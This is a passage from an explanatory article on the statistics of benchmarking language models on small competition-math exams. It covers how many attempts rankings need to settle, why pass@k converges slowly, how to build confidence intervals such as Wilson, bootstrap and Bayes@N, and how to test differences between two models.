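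| HMMT 2025 | 1.6 to 47.4 | 23.3 to 72.8 | 55.6 to 76.5 |
| BrUMO 2025 | 1.8 to 68.4 | 35.4 to 74.8 | 40.3 to 77.1 |

Which models are ranked matters more than how many, as the wide ranges for groups of five show. On BrUMO, the ranking took about 60 attempts per problem to settle for several groups of five that included both LIMO-v2 (65.1%) and NVIDIA-Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 (64.9%), but fewer than two for a group in which no two models had close scores.

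If twice as many models share the same range of scores, the typical gap between neighbours halves and the typical pair takes four times as many attempts to settle. The ranking also has more pairs that must settle. With ten equally close and independent pairs, each with a 95% chance of having settled, the chance that all ten have settled is only about 60%.

The means in the table can't exceed 80, so they understate the effect. A group mean of 79 indicates that most sequences were still changing at or near the end of the data, not that 79 attempts are usually enough.

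The paper reports that the ranking of all 20 models fails to converge on any of the four exams. But a single failure among 100,000 sequences counts as non-convergence, so this result doesn't show how often a typical 20-model ranking would fail. The group means for 15 models are better evidence that 80 attempts are too few to settle exact rankings of this size.

A larger leaderboard takes far longer to settle into its exact order, but it puts about the same share of pairs in the right order as a small one. Hariri and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of 5, 10 and 15 models for each exam and ranked them from one attempt per problem. On AIME 2024, the best rule's average τ against the 80-attempt ranking was 0.769 with five models and 0.780 with fifteen. On HMMT it stayed between 0.788 and 0.790. The spread between groups shrank as the groups grew, falling from 0.209 to 0.057 on AIME 2024.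 For a leaderboard of 20 models, an evaluator would do better to set a target for τ, or for the few places that readers care about, than to wait for an exact match.

### Why pass@k settles more slowly

Some leaderboards rank models by pass@k instead of the average score. The usual estimate takes all N recorded attempts at a problem, c of them right, and calculates the chance that k attempts picked from them at random include at least one right answer:

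$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}.$$

In *Don't Pass@k*, the best pass@k ranking settled after 69.5 attempts per problem on HMMT, compared with 44.2 for the ranking by average score, and after 48.5 on BrUMO, compared with 27.1. On the two AIME exams, the pass@k rankings often failed to settle within 80 attempts, and according to the appendix, pass@4 and pass@8 didn't converge.

Part of the reason is noise. A model with a solve rate of $p$ on a problem has a pass@8 of $1-(1-p)^8$ on it. At a solve rate of 50%, pass@8 is already 99.6%, and a small error in the estimated solve rate hardly changes it. At 5%, pass@8 is 34%, and a one-point error in the solve rate changes it by more than five points. Most of the noise in pass@8 therefore comes from hard problems that the model rarely solves, and a 30-problem exam may have only a handful of those. The easier problems, which help separate models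 by average score, do almost nothing to separate them by pass@8.

The simulation isolates this effect because the true solve rates are known and all the metrics eventually produce the same ranking. The average score still approached that ranking faster than pass@2, pass@4, pass@8 and a stricter variant that requires all k attempts to be right.

With real models, pass@k also measures something different from the paper's reference, which is the ranking by average score over 80 attempts. A model that solves many problems only some of the time can beat a more consistent one on pass@k and still have a lower average. In the follow-up study, the HMMT rankings by pass@2 and by average score had a τ of 0.937 with each other even though both used all 80 attempts, which means they ordered about six of the 190 pairs among 20 models differently. More attempts would not remove a true difference of this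 kind. If the sequences were shuffles, they would all have ended at the same pass@k ranking, so the complete failure of pass@4 and pass@8 must have come mostly from such differences.

The comparison is a good reason to avoid pass@k for deciding which model has the higher average score. It doesn't show how many attempts a pass@k ranking needs to reach its own long-run order. An evaluator interested in pass@k itself would have to repeat the analysis with the 80-attempt pass@k ranking as the reference, and draw the runs with replacement.

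### Rankings from a single attempt

Many evaluators can run only one attempt per problem. Hariri and colleagues tested how good a ranking this gives, using the same four exams and all 20 models. They ranked the models from each of the 80 runs separately and compared each ranking with the one based on average scores over all 80. The best of the 69 rules that work with one attempt reached an average τ of 0.779 on AIME 2024, 0.798 on AIME 2025, 0.790 on HMMT and 0.858 on BrUMO. A single run therefore puts 13 to 21 of the 190 pairs of models in the wrong order on average, so it can tell strong models from weak ones but can't reliably order models that rank close together.

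A more elaborate ranking rule doesn't help much. The plain average tied for first place with 20 other rules on HMMT, and did so again when the study pooled the four exams' 120 problems, where τ rose to 0.865.

The study also compared each rule's single-attempt ranking with that rule's own ranking from all 80 attempts, and found that a ranking can settle quickly without being right. On the pooled problems, a voting method called Nanson's rule was the most consistent with itself (τ = 0.892), but its agreement with the ranking by average was only 0.807, so it settled quickly on a somewhat different order.

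Two sensible ranking rules can disagree even with unlimited data. Hariri and colleagues construct an example with eight problems and three models, here called A, B and C. Each model gives the same answer to a given problem on every attempt.

| Number of problems | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | right | right | wrong |

Model A ranks first by average score with six right answers, B second with five and C last with two. The Bradley–Terry method, which many leaderboards use for head-to-head comparisons, estimates each model's strength from the problems that one model solves and another doesn't. It ranks B first, mainly because C solves two problems that A misses but none that B misses. Repeating the exam a thousand times would change neither ranking. A claim that a ranking has converged is therefore incomplete without the rule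 that produced it and the reference it was compared with.

The best single-attempt results on three of the exams came from a rule that counts a greedy answer to each problem as one extra attempt. Each model produced this answer by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. The greedy answers carry half of the weight when there is one sampled attempt per problem, and 1/11 when there are ten.

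| Exam | τ between greedy and 80-attempt rankings | Change in average τ at one attempt | Reduction in the spread of τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.739 | +0.020 | 42% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.660 | +0.008 | 17% |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.635 | −0.022 | 16% |
| BrUMO 2025 | 0.768 | +0.049 | 52% |

The greedy answers are the same in every repetition, so giving them half the weight is bound to reduce the spread between rankings, whether or not the rankings are accurate. The change in average τ is a better test, and it was small on AIME and negative on HMMT. On the pooled problems the shortcut made the rankings clearly worse, lowering τ from 0.865 to 0.786.

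The gains were larger on exams where the greedy ranking agreed more closely with the 80-attempt ranking, though four exams are a small sample for a general rule. Hariri and colleagues advise checking this agreement on a small pilot before using greedy answers. But a small pilot gives only a noisy ranking to compare against, and an evaluator with enough attempts to measure the agreement well has little need for greedy answers.

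*Don't Pass@k* found a similar trade-off when it used results from an older version of a model to help rank a newer one. In a simulation with eight pairs of old and new models, the old results improved the ranking when there were few new attempts. But the model updates had changed the true order in about 86% of cases, and when eight or more old attempts per problem were included, they eventually made the new ranking worse.

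## Building an interval from a few dozen problems

The margins and settling times so far apply to the fixed-exam score. Judging how good a model is at competition mathematics requires an interval for its population score instead. On a 30-problem exam, that interval stays wide no matter how many attempts the model makes.

### How data noise and prediction noise add up

Suppose the M problems are independent random draws from a large population, in which the solve rate $p$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\text{Var}(p)$. The mean $\mu$ is the population score. The model attempts problem $i$ N times and gets a share $\hat p_i$ right. The distance between that share and the population score has two parts:

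$$\hat p_i - \mu = (p_i - \mu) + (\hat p_i - p_i).$$

The difference $p_i - \mu$ is data noise, and the difference $\hat p_i - p_i$ is prediction noise.

Squaring both sides and averaging over all possible problems and attempts gives the variance of $\hat p_i$. The data noise contributes $\text{Var}(p)$. For a problem with solve rate $p_i$, the prediction noise has variance $p_i(1-p_i)/N$, which averages to $E[p(1-p)]/N$ over the population. The product of the two parts contributes nothing, because the prediction noise averages to zero whatever the solve rate is. Since avg@N is the mean of M independent shares, its variance is smaller by a factor of M:

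$$\text{Var}(\text{avg@}N) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\text{Var}(p) + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{N}\right).$$

Only the prediction noise is divided by N. For a model with evenly spread solve rates, $\text{Var}(p)$ is 1/12 and $E[p(1-p)]$ is 1/6, which gives these values for 30 problems:

| Attempts per problem | Data noise (points) | Prediction noise (points) | Standard error (points) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
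| 1 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 9.1 | ±17.9 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 | ±12.7 |
| 16 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5.6 | ±11.0 |
| 64 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 5.4 | ±10.5 |
| Unlimited | 5.3 | 0 | 5.3 | ±10.3 |

The squares of the two kinds of noise add, so the larger one mostly determines the total. With 16 or more attempts per problem, removing the remaining prediction noise would narrow the margin of error by less than a point.

Miller derives the same split and calculates how the variance falls in this example. Two attempts per problem remove a third of a single run's variance, four remove half, and unlimited attempts remove only two-thirds. He advises against adding more attempts once $E[p(1-p)]/N$ is much smaller than $\text{Var}(p)$, which here means once N is much larger than 2. For a margin of ±2 points, the evaluator would need about 2,400 problems with one attempt at each, 1,200 with four, or 800 with unlimited attempts.

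With one attempt per problem, the two terms in the formula add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$, whatever the spread of solve rates. Any model with a population score of 50% therefore has a standard error of 9.1 points after a single run of 30 problems. Repeated attempts can remove more of this error for some models than for others. If a model solves half of all problems every time and the rest never, repetition doesn't reduce the error at all.

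Real models on AIME have more data noise than the evenly spread model. Data noise alone gives a standard error of 6.0 to 7.6 points across the four models and two exams, calculated from the averages and single-run standard deviations in Zhu and colleagues' 64-run series. Even with unlimited attempts, the 95% interval for the population score would still be ±12 to ±15 points.

### How much repetition narrows real intervals

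Zhou and colleagues measured the split directly by giving 16 models five attempts at each of 99 programming problems. They excluded two models from their summary figures because the settings were inconsistent or outside the evaluators' control. For the median of the other 14, unlimited attempts per problem would reduce the score's variance by a factor of 1.34 compared with a single run, making the interval 14% narrower. The narrowing ranged from 2% for Qwen-Turbo to 23% for Gemini 3 Flash.

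The gain was small because, on average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. After five attempts, prediction noise made up only 6.4% of the median model's remaining variance, so a sixth attempt could reduce that variance only slightly.

Repetition may help more on AIME, which evaluators usually run at temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0. Zhou and colleagues sampled at 0.3, and attempts tend to vary more at higher temperatures. Repetition would also remove more prediction noise on a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge both limits and don't extend their 14% figure to other benchmarks.

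The AIME data from Zhu and colleagues show a larger gain. By the same calculation as above, unlimited attempts would narrow the eight intervals by 18% to 31% compared with a single run, with a median of 24%. The models, problems and settings all differ from those of Zhou and colleagues, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of temperature. The data do suggest that evaluators should expect repeated attempts to narrow a population interval on AIME by about a quarter.

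Lowering the temperature to remove prediction noise can increase the data noise. In a version of Miller's true-or-false example with solve rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, switching to temperature 0 turns every solve rate into 0 or 1, which triples $\text{Var}(p)$ from 1/12 to 1/4. On 30 questions, the standard error is then 9.1 points however many attempts are made, whereas at temperature 1 repeated attempts could bring it down to 5.3.

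### What goes wrong when attempts are pooled

Pooling all the attempts as if each came from a separate problem made Zhou and colleagues' intervals about half the correct width for the population score and about twice the correct width for the fixed-exam score. For GPT-4.1, the pooled interval was 8.6 points wide, when it should have been 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 for the same 99.

Both errors depend on the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in single answers that comes from differences between problems:

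$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\text{Var}(p) + E[p(1-p)]}.$$

For the population score, the pooled interval is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(N-1)\rho}$, because five answers to one problem carry less information about the population than answers to five problems. For the fixed-exam score, it is too wide by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$, because the formula counts stable differences between problems as noise. The median $\rho$ in Zhou and colleagues' data was 0.744, which gives a factor of 2.0 in both cases, close to the 2.05 and 1.96 they measured.

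The two factors happen to match at five attempts per problem. The pooled interval's error for the fixed exam doesn't depend on N, but its error for the population score grows with N. Under Wang's U-shaped curve, where $\rho$ is 0.5, the pooled interval is too narrow for the population score by a factor of 1.6 with 4 attempts per problem, 2.9 with 16 and 5.7 with 64. An evaluator who pools can therefore make that interval as narrow as they like by running the same 30 problems more times.

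Zhou and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of cases in which an interval contains the true value. For each of three models, they simulated 1,000 datasets with known solve rates. The pooled 95% intervals contained the population score in only 60% to 72% of the datasets, but the fixed-exam score in at least 99.6%.

Some papers still report pooled intervals. *KACE* (2026), which tests a way of adapting the context given to a model, ran its methods on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 with several seeds and reports an exact interval for each method's pooled score. It compares methods more carefully, by resampling whole problems, and warns that treating every attempt as independent understates the uncertainty when attempts at the same problem resemble each other. This warning also applies to its pooled intervals if a reader takes them as statements about new problems. The paper claims that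 its method scored higher, but not that the difference is statistically significant.

### Small samples and perfect scores

The ordinary 95% interval relies on the bell-curve approximation used earlier, which comes from the central limit theorem (CLT). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions are too small for this approximation.

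To test this by simulation, they drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1. For each one, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in total, with one attempt per question. They then built intervals by several methods and counted how often each contained the true accuracy. The ordinary interval, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), and the bootstrap interval, which comes from resampling the questions, contained it less often than their stated confidence level. Even with 100 questions, 95% CLT intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval performed well at every size.

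The failure is most obvious when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. The usual standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/M}$, is then zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, even though 30 answers can't prove that a model always or never succeeds. With 27 to 29 correct answers out of 30, the interval extends above 100%. Both failures appeared when Bowyer and colleagues applied the method to MathArena's results for the 15 problems of AIME II 2025.

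These cases are common at the top of today's tables. A model with a population score of 95% has a 21% chance of getting all 30 problems right in a single run, and each time it does, the ordinary interval misses the true score. At a population score of 90%, the ordinary interval also misses after 29 right answers, so it covers the true score only 81% of the time, based on an exact count of the possible outcomes. The Wilson interval covers it 97% of the time.

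The Wilson interval avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate for the true score instead of from the observed one. It keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed share $\hat p$. Solving for the two ends, with $z = 1.96$, gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2M} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{M} + \frac{z^2}{4M^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{M}}.$$

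The Bayesian method first assumes that every score between 0 and 100% is equally likely. After $c$ right answers out of $M$, the updated probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters $1+c$ and $1+M-c$, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. A third option, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

| Method | Interval after 30 right out of 30 |
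|---|---|
| Ordinary, t-based or bootstrap | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 88.6% to 100% |
| Beta posterior | 88.8% to 99.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 88.4% to 100% |

The intervals for 0 right out of 30 are mirror images of these. The three usable methods differ by less than half a point here, so the choice among them matters much less than avoiding the ordinary interval.

Miller views the CLT more favourably, but he recommends it for evaluations with many questions, so the disagreement is mostly about how many are enough. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a threshold. They argue that the alternatives are as easy to calculate and no worse on large benchmarks, which is a good reason to use them for single runs of any size.

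### Intervals that accept repeated attempts

The Wilson, Beta and Clopper–Pearson intervals are calculated from counts of right and wrong answers, with one answer per problem. With four attempts per problem, a problem's score can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and these methods can't use the fractional scores. MathArena makes four attempts, but Bowyer and colleagues used only each model's first attempt in their AIME analysis. This keeps the interval valid but gives up the reduction in prediction noise from averaging all four.

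A t-based interval does work with fractions. The evaluator averages the attempts at each problem, calculates the standard deviation of the M averages and divides it by $\sqrt M$ to get the standard error, as Miller also recommends. Data noise and prediction noise don't need to be estimated separately, because the spread of the averages already includes both. The interval uses a larger multiplier than 1.96, as in the three-problem example at the start, but for 30 problems the multiplier is only 2.045.

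With 30 problems, a t-based interval is only 4% wider than the ordinary one. Bowyer and colleagues dismiss t-based intervals as too wide to be useful, but they tested them on the difference between two models and saw extreme widths only with very few questions. The main weakness of a t-based interval is at extreme scores, where it can extend above 100%, or shrink to a single point if the model gets every attempt right.

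The problem-level bootstrap also works with fractional problem scores. The evaluator draws 30 problems at random from the exam, with replacement, and averages their scores. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form the interval. On 30 problems, it is about 6% narrower than the t-based interval, and it also shrinks to zero width when every problem has a perfect score.

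Zhou and colleagues use a two-level bootstrap, which also redraws the attempts within each chosen problem. This counts some of the prediction noise twice, since the observed averages already contain it. In their simulations, the double counting widened the interval by 0.3% to 4.8%, which roughly offset the one-level bootstrap's tendency to produce slightly narrow intervals. Coverage was 94.9% to 95.6% with two levels and 93.5% to 94.8% with one. These results are for 99 problems, and both methods may do worse with 30.

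An interval for the fixed-exam score keeps the problems fixed and uses $s/\sqrt N$ as the standard error, with the corrected estimate of $s$ described earlier. In the same simulations, this interval contained the fixed-exam score in 91.3% to 94.5% of datasets. The interval from resampling attempts within each problem contained it in only 86.3% to 90.5%, because resampling omits the correction for small numbers of attempts. This omission multiplies the interval's width by $\sqrt{(N-1)/N}$, making it 13% too narrow with four attempts per problem and 29% too narrow with two.

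A method from Bowyer and colleagues handles both repeated attempts and extreme scores. They propose it for groups of related questions, such as several about one passage, but repeated attempts at a problem also form a group. They assume that the solve rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters $d\theta$ and $d(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the population score and $d$ describes how similar the problems are. Wang's U-shaped curve is the case $d = 1$, and the evenly spread model is the case $\theta = 0.5$ and $d = 2$. They draw 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ at random, weight each by how well it predicts the number of right answers in each group, and read the interval from the weighted values of $\theta$.

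In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with grouped questions, this was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. The ordinary standard error adjusted for groups, which Miller recommends for related questions, had coverage that was too low when there was little data. The method depends on starting assumptions about $\theta$ and $d$, which matter more when there are few problems. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulations with true values of $\theta$ that didn't match their assumptions, coverage stayed close to the target.

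| Method | Accepts repeated attempts | Applies to | Usable for a perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson or Beta posterior | No | Population score | Yes |
| t-based, from problem averages | Yes | Population score | No |
| Problem-level bootstrap | Yes | Population score | No |
| Beta model with grouped attempts | Yes | Population score | Yes |
| $s/\sqrt N$ | Yes | Fixed-exam score | No |

### Bayes@N

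Bayes@N, the estimator behind the rankings in *Don't Pass@k*, also gives an interval. Bayes@N starts from the assumption that every solve rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely for each problem separately. If the model gets $c_i$ of its N attempts at problem $i$ right, the estimated score is

$$\mu_B = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{c_i+1}{N+2},$$

and its standard deviation is

$$\sigma_B = \frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N+3}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{(c_i+1)(N-c_i+1)}{(N+2)^2}}.$$

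The 95% interval is approximately $\mu_B \pm 1.96\,\sigma_B$. *Don't Pass@k* also gives versions for partial credit and for earlier results. The interval is for the model's average over the M problems on the exam, so it leaves out data noise and can't support a claim about new problems. The paper cites simulations by Bowyer and colleagues as evidence that Bayesian intervals with this kind of starting assumption are well calibrated, but those simulations tested a single assumption about the model's overall accuracy rather than a separate one for each problem.

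Assuming that a solve rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 amounts to adding one right and one wrong attempt to every problem. A model that gets all four attempts right on every problem therefore gets an estimate of 5/6, or 83.3%. For 30 problems, the interval runs from 78.3% to 88.4%. If the fixed-exam score were 88.4% or lower, the chance of 120 right answers out of 120 would be below one in a million, so the data rule out the whole interval. An exact calculation gives an interval of 97.0% to 100%.

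The assumption seems neutral for one problem, but if 30 solve rates are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, their average is very likely to be near 50%. Before the model has answered anything, Bayes@N in effect assigns a 95% probability to an exam score between 40% and 60%.

More attempts weaken this pull, but they narrow the interval faster. Even with 64 attempts per problem, a typical Bayes@N interval for the near-perfect model from earlier would run from 94.5% to 96.0%, which is below the model's fixed-exam score of 96.7%.

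The pull towards 50% leaves rankings unchanged. To remove it from a reported score, *Don't Pass@k* gives a conversion that keeps avg@N as the estimate and multiplies $\sigma_B$ by $(N+2)/N$. For the evenly spread model, the converted interval is conservative, too wide by about 22% with 4 attempts per problem and 6% with 16. Unlike $s/\sqrt N$, it also gives a sensible lower end for a perfect record, which is 92.4% with four attempts at each of 30 problems.

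### One exam, eleven intervals

The earlier four-attempt pilot, in which the model averaged 64.2%, can illustrate these methods. Suppose the model solved 19 of the 30 problems (63.3%) on its first attempt.

| Method | Answers used | 95% interval | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Population score** | | | |
| Ordinary | First attempts | 46.1% to 80.6% | 34.5 |
| Wilson | First attempts | 45.5% to 78.1% | 32.6 |
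| Beta posterior | First attempts | 45.4% to 78.2% | 32.8 |
| Clopper–Pearson | First attempts | 43.9% to 80.1% | 36.2 |
| t-based | All | 49.9% to 78.4% | 28.5 |
| Problem-level bootstrap | All | about 50% to 77% | about 27 |
| Two-level bootstrap | All | about 49% to 78% | about 29 |
| **Fixed-exam score** | | | |
| $s/\sqrt N$ | All | 58.0% to 70.4% | 12.4 |
| Bayes@N | All | 53.7% to 65.2% | 11.4 |
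| Bayes@N, converted | All | 55.6% to 72.7% | 17.2 |
| **Neither** | | | |
| Wilson, pooled | All 120 as separate problems | 55.3% to 72.2% | 16.9 |

The 30 problem averages have a standard deviation of 38.1 points. Dividing by $\sqrt{30}$ gives a standard error of 7.0 points, and multiplying that by the t critical value of 2.045 gives the interval a margin of ±14.2 points.

The choice of target affects the interval much more than the choice of method. The seven intervals for the population score have similar endpoints, and using all four attempts instead of one narrows them by about an eighth. The fixed-exam interval from $s/\sqrt N$ is less than half as wide as any of them. The pooled interval's width is between these, and looks reasonable enough that a reader could not notice the mistake.

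Bayes@N estimates the score at 59.4%, almost five points below the observed average, which is barely inside the interval. The method pulls scores toward 50%, and this model's score isn't far from that, so the pull is much weaker than it would be for one of today's leading models.

The same data also show how additional attempts would narrow the margins. The corrected estimate of $E[p(1-p)]$ is 0.119. Subtracting a quarter of that from the variance of the problem averages, 0.145, leaves 0.115 for $\text{Var}(p)$. The t-based margin would shrink from ±14.2 to about ±13.1 points with 16 attempts per problem, and to ±12.7 with unlimited attempts. The margin for the fixed-exam score would halve with 16 attempts, from ±6.2 to ±3.1.

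### Choosing and reporting an interval

For a single run, the Wilson interval is the simplest good choice. With repeated attempts and a score that isn't close to 0 or 100%, a t-based interval from the problem averages is enough, and you can calculate it in a spreadsheet. The two-level bootstrap takes more work and gives nearly the same interval.

For scores above about 90%, the Beta model with grouped attempts is the better choice. An evaluator who doesn't want to program it can put avg@N and the number of problems, M, into the Wilson formula. The resulting interval will be too wide, because the formula uses the variance of a single run, but it won't exceed 100% or shrink to zero width. If every attempt on 30 problems is correct, the interval is 88.6% to 100%, regardless of the number of attempts per problem.

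None of these intervals accounts for the possibility that exam problems may not be random draws, so giving their endpoints to a decimal place would overstate their precision. A report on the example above could give the score as "64% (58% to 70% on these problems, 50% to 78% on new ones)". Comparing two models requires a different calculation, because both are tested on the same problems and much of the data noise cancels out.

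*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* calls its AIME results descriptive and rests its main claims on 221 problems from MATH-500, because its interval on 59 AIME problems is about ±13 to ±16 points. On AIME, a model trained repeatedly on the same few hundred solutions fell from 69.9% to 22.0% after a short further round of training on unrelated instructions, a drop far too large for the choice of problems to explain. In the same test, the untrained model fell from 75.8% to 71.6%, and another trained model rose from 72.0% to 75.4%. These two changes are well within the interval, yet training papers typically report AIME improvements of about that size.

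## Telling two models apart

The difference between two models' scores has noise from both, so measuring it to a given precision takes more attempts than measuring either score alone. How many more depends on whether the claim is about these 30 problems or about new ones. If the same problems are hard for both models, a comparison on new problems becomes more precise, but a comparison on a fixed exam does not.

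### One extra problem on a fixed exam

Suppose models A and B each make N attempts at every problem. Their answers are independent, so the variances of the two averages add up, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{fixed}} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{N}}.$$

If both models have the evenly spread solve rates used earlier, with s = 7.45 points, the difference between their scores on one run each has a standard deviation of 7.45√2, or about 10.5 points.

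One extra problem on a 30-problem exam is worth 3.3 points. An observed difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a difference of 3.3 points, that takes

$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.96 \times 10.54}{3.33}\right)^2 = 38.4,$$

or 39 attempts per problem by each model.

An evaluator who plans for 39 attempts will often be disappointed. If the true difference is exactly 3.3 points, the observed one will fall below 3.3 about half the time, so the experiment has only a 50% chance of finding a significant difference. This chance is called the power of the experiment, and the usual target is 80%. To reach it, the true difference δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

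$$N \ge \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(s_A^2+s_B^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

For one extra problem, this gives 79 attempts. The table also shows the number of attempts needed when s is 5.7 points, the typical value in the 64-run experiments.

| True difference | N to just reach significance, s = 7.45 | N for 80% power, s = 7.45 | N for 80% power, s = 5.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 427 | 873 | 511 |
| 2 points | 107 | 219 | 128 |
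| 3.3 points (one problem) | 39 | 79 | 46 |
| 6.7 points (two problems) | 10 | 20 | 12 |

The 8 to 16 attempts common in training papers are therefore about right for detecting a gain of two problems, but far too few for a gain of one. Both models need enough attempts. If a baseline with an s of 7.45 has only eight, its own standard error is 2.6 points, so a 3.3-point difference can't reach significance no matter how many attempts the new model gets.

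On a fixed exam, each problem's difficulty is constant and adds no noise, so matching the two models' results problem by problem doesn't reduce the noise in the comparison. Subtracting B's result from A's on a problem leaves the true gap on that problem plus two independent random errors. An ordinary paired test would overstate the uncertainty, because it treats variation in the true gap from problem to problem as noise.

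### The same data and new problems

Pairing becomes useful when the claim is about the population. Let $d_i = p_{A,i} - p_{B,i}$ be the true gap on problem $i$. By the same split into data noise and prediction noise as for a single model, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{pop}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\left(\text{Var}(d) + \frac{E[p_A(1-p_A)] + E[p_B(1-p_B)]}{N}\right)}.$$

The data noise now depends on how much the gap varies between problems:

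$$\text{Var}(d) = \text{Var}(p_A) + \text{Var}(p_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(p_A, p_B).$$

If the same problems are hard for both models, the covariance is large and most of the data noise cancels. An unpaired analysis leaves out the covariance and treats the models as if they had been tested on different problems.

The next table applies this to two models with evenly spread solve rates on 30 problems. It shows the smallest observed difference, in points, that would be significant.

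| Correlation between the models' solve rates | 4 attempts | 79 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (or unpaired analysis) | 17.9 | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 14.6 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| 0.8 | 12.2 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 11.3 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.95 | 10.8 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Fixed exam, for comparison | 10.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

With 79 attempts per problem, we can usually detect a one-problem difference between two models on the fixed exam, but we can't establish that difference for new problems at any of these correlations. Even with unlimited attempts, we would have an 80% chance of establishing it only if the correlation were at least about 0.975, which means the gap between the models would vary by no more than about 6.5 points from problem to problem.

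Miller recommends pairing because it reduces variance without extra sampling. In his example, with 198 questions, evenly spread solve rates and a correlation of 0.5, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5. An arithmetic slip puts the variance of the gap at 1/9 instead of 1/12. Correcting it gives 12.9 and 6.8 points, so repetition helps slightly more than he calculated.

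In a paired analysis, the evaluator subtracts one model's average on each problem from the other's and calculates the t-based interval from the previous section on the M differences. The spread of these differences already reflects the correlation, so it doesn't need a separate estimate.

A sign-flip test avoids the bell-curve approximation. If neither model is better, each problem's difference is as likely to favour A as B. The test therefore gives each difference a random sign, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

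Suppose model A always solves one problem that model B never solves, and the two perform identically on the other 29. A is certainly better on this exam, by 3.3 points, but the sign-flip test gives a p-value of 1 because flipping the only non-zero difference doesn't change the size of the average. If each model's answer to a problem never varies between attempts, A has to win at least six problems, worth 20 points, and lose none before the p-value falls below 0.05 (2/64, or 0.03). A gain spread over many problems is much better evidence about new problems than an equally large gain from one or two.

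*KACE* uses the sign-flip test for its comparisons on AIME 2025 and on MATH-HARD, a separate set of 50 problems. On MATH-HARD, with three seeds, its method beat a best-of-5 baseline by 4.7 points, but the paper doesn't claim this difference is significant.

### How much noise real comparisons contain

The value of pairing and repetition depends on how similar real models are. Wang (2025, revised 2026) measured this for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks, keeping only pairs with fairly close scores because the others need no test. In most of these comparisons, prediction noise exceeded data noise, so averaging over attempts made the test considerably more powerful.

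His example for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, assumes a model that solves half of them:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one attempt | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone gains little, because pairing leaves the prediction noise and averaging leaves the differences in difficulty between problems. An evaluator needs both to bring the smallest statistically significant difference down to 2 to 4 points. To have an 80% chance of detection, the true difference must be about 1.4 times that threshold.

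On MATH-500, where Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise with one attempt. If it were exactly half, four attempts per problem would make the two equal, and unlimited attempts would cut the total standard error by a factor of 2.2. For the two training runs from a shared checkpoint described earlier, the ratio was about a sixth, so making the two equal would take about 36 attempts. Averaging results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the observed difference between those runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

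AIME has far fewer problems than HumanEval, so its standard error is larger. If two models on a 30-problem exam were as similar as Wang's typical HumanEval pair, the 2 to 4 points would become about 5 to 9. This is only a rough guide, since AIME may separate models differently, but it suggests that 30 problems are too few to establish a difference of one or two points between typical models, even with unlimited attempts.

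For published scores with one attempt per question, Wang also gives the rule that the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one score, $\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)/M}$. For two models near 50% on 30 problems, that is 9.1 points, so with a single run of each, the difference has to be about 18 points to be significant.

A statistically significant difference may not matter in practice. In another of Wang's examples, model A solves each of 100 true-or-false questions 60% of the time, and model B solves each 61% of the time. With enough attempts the difference becomes significant, yet both models would score 100% if they answered by majority vote over many attempts. An evaluator should therefore decide in advance how large a difference matters.

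### Why repetition helps comparisons more than single scores

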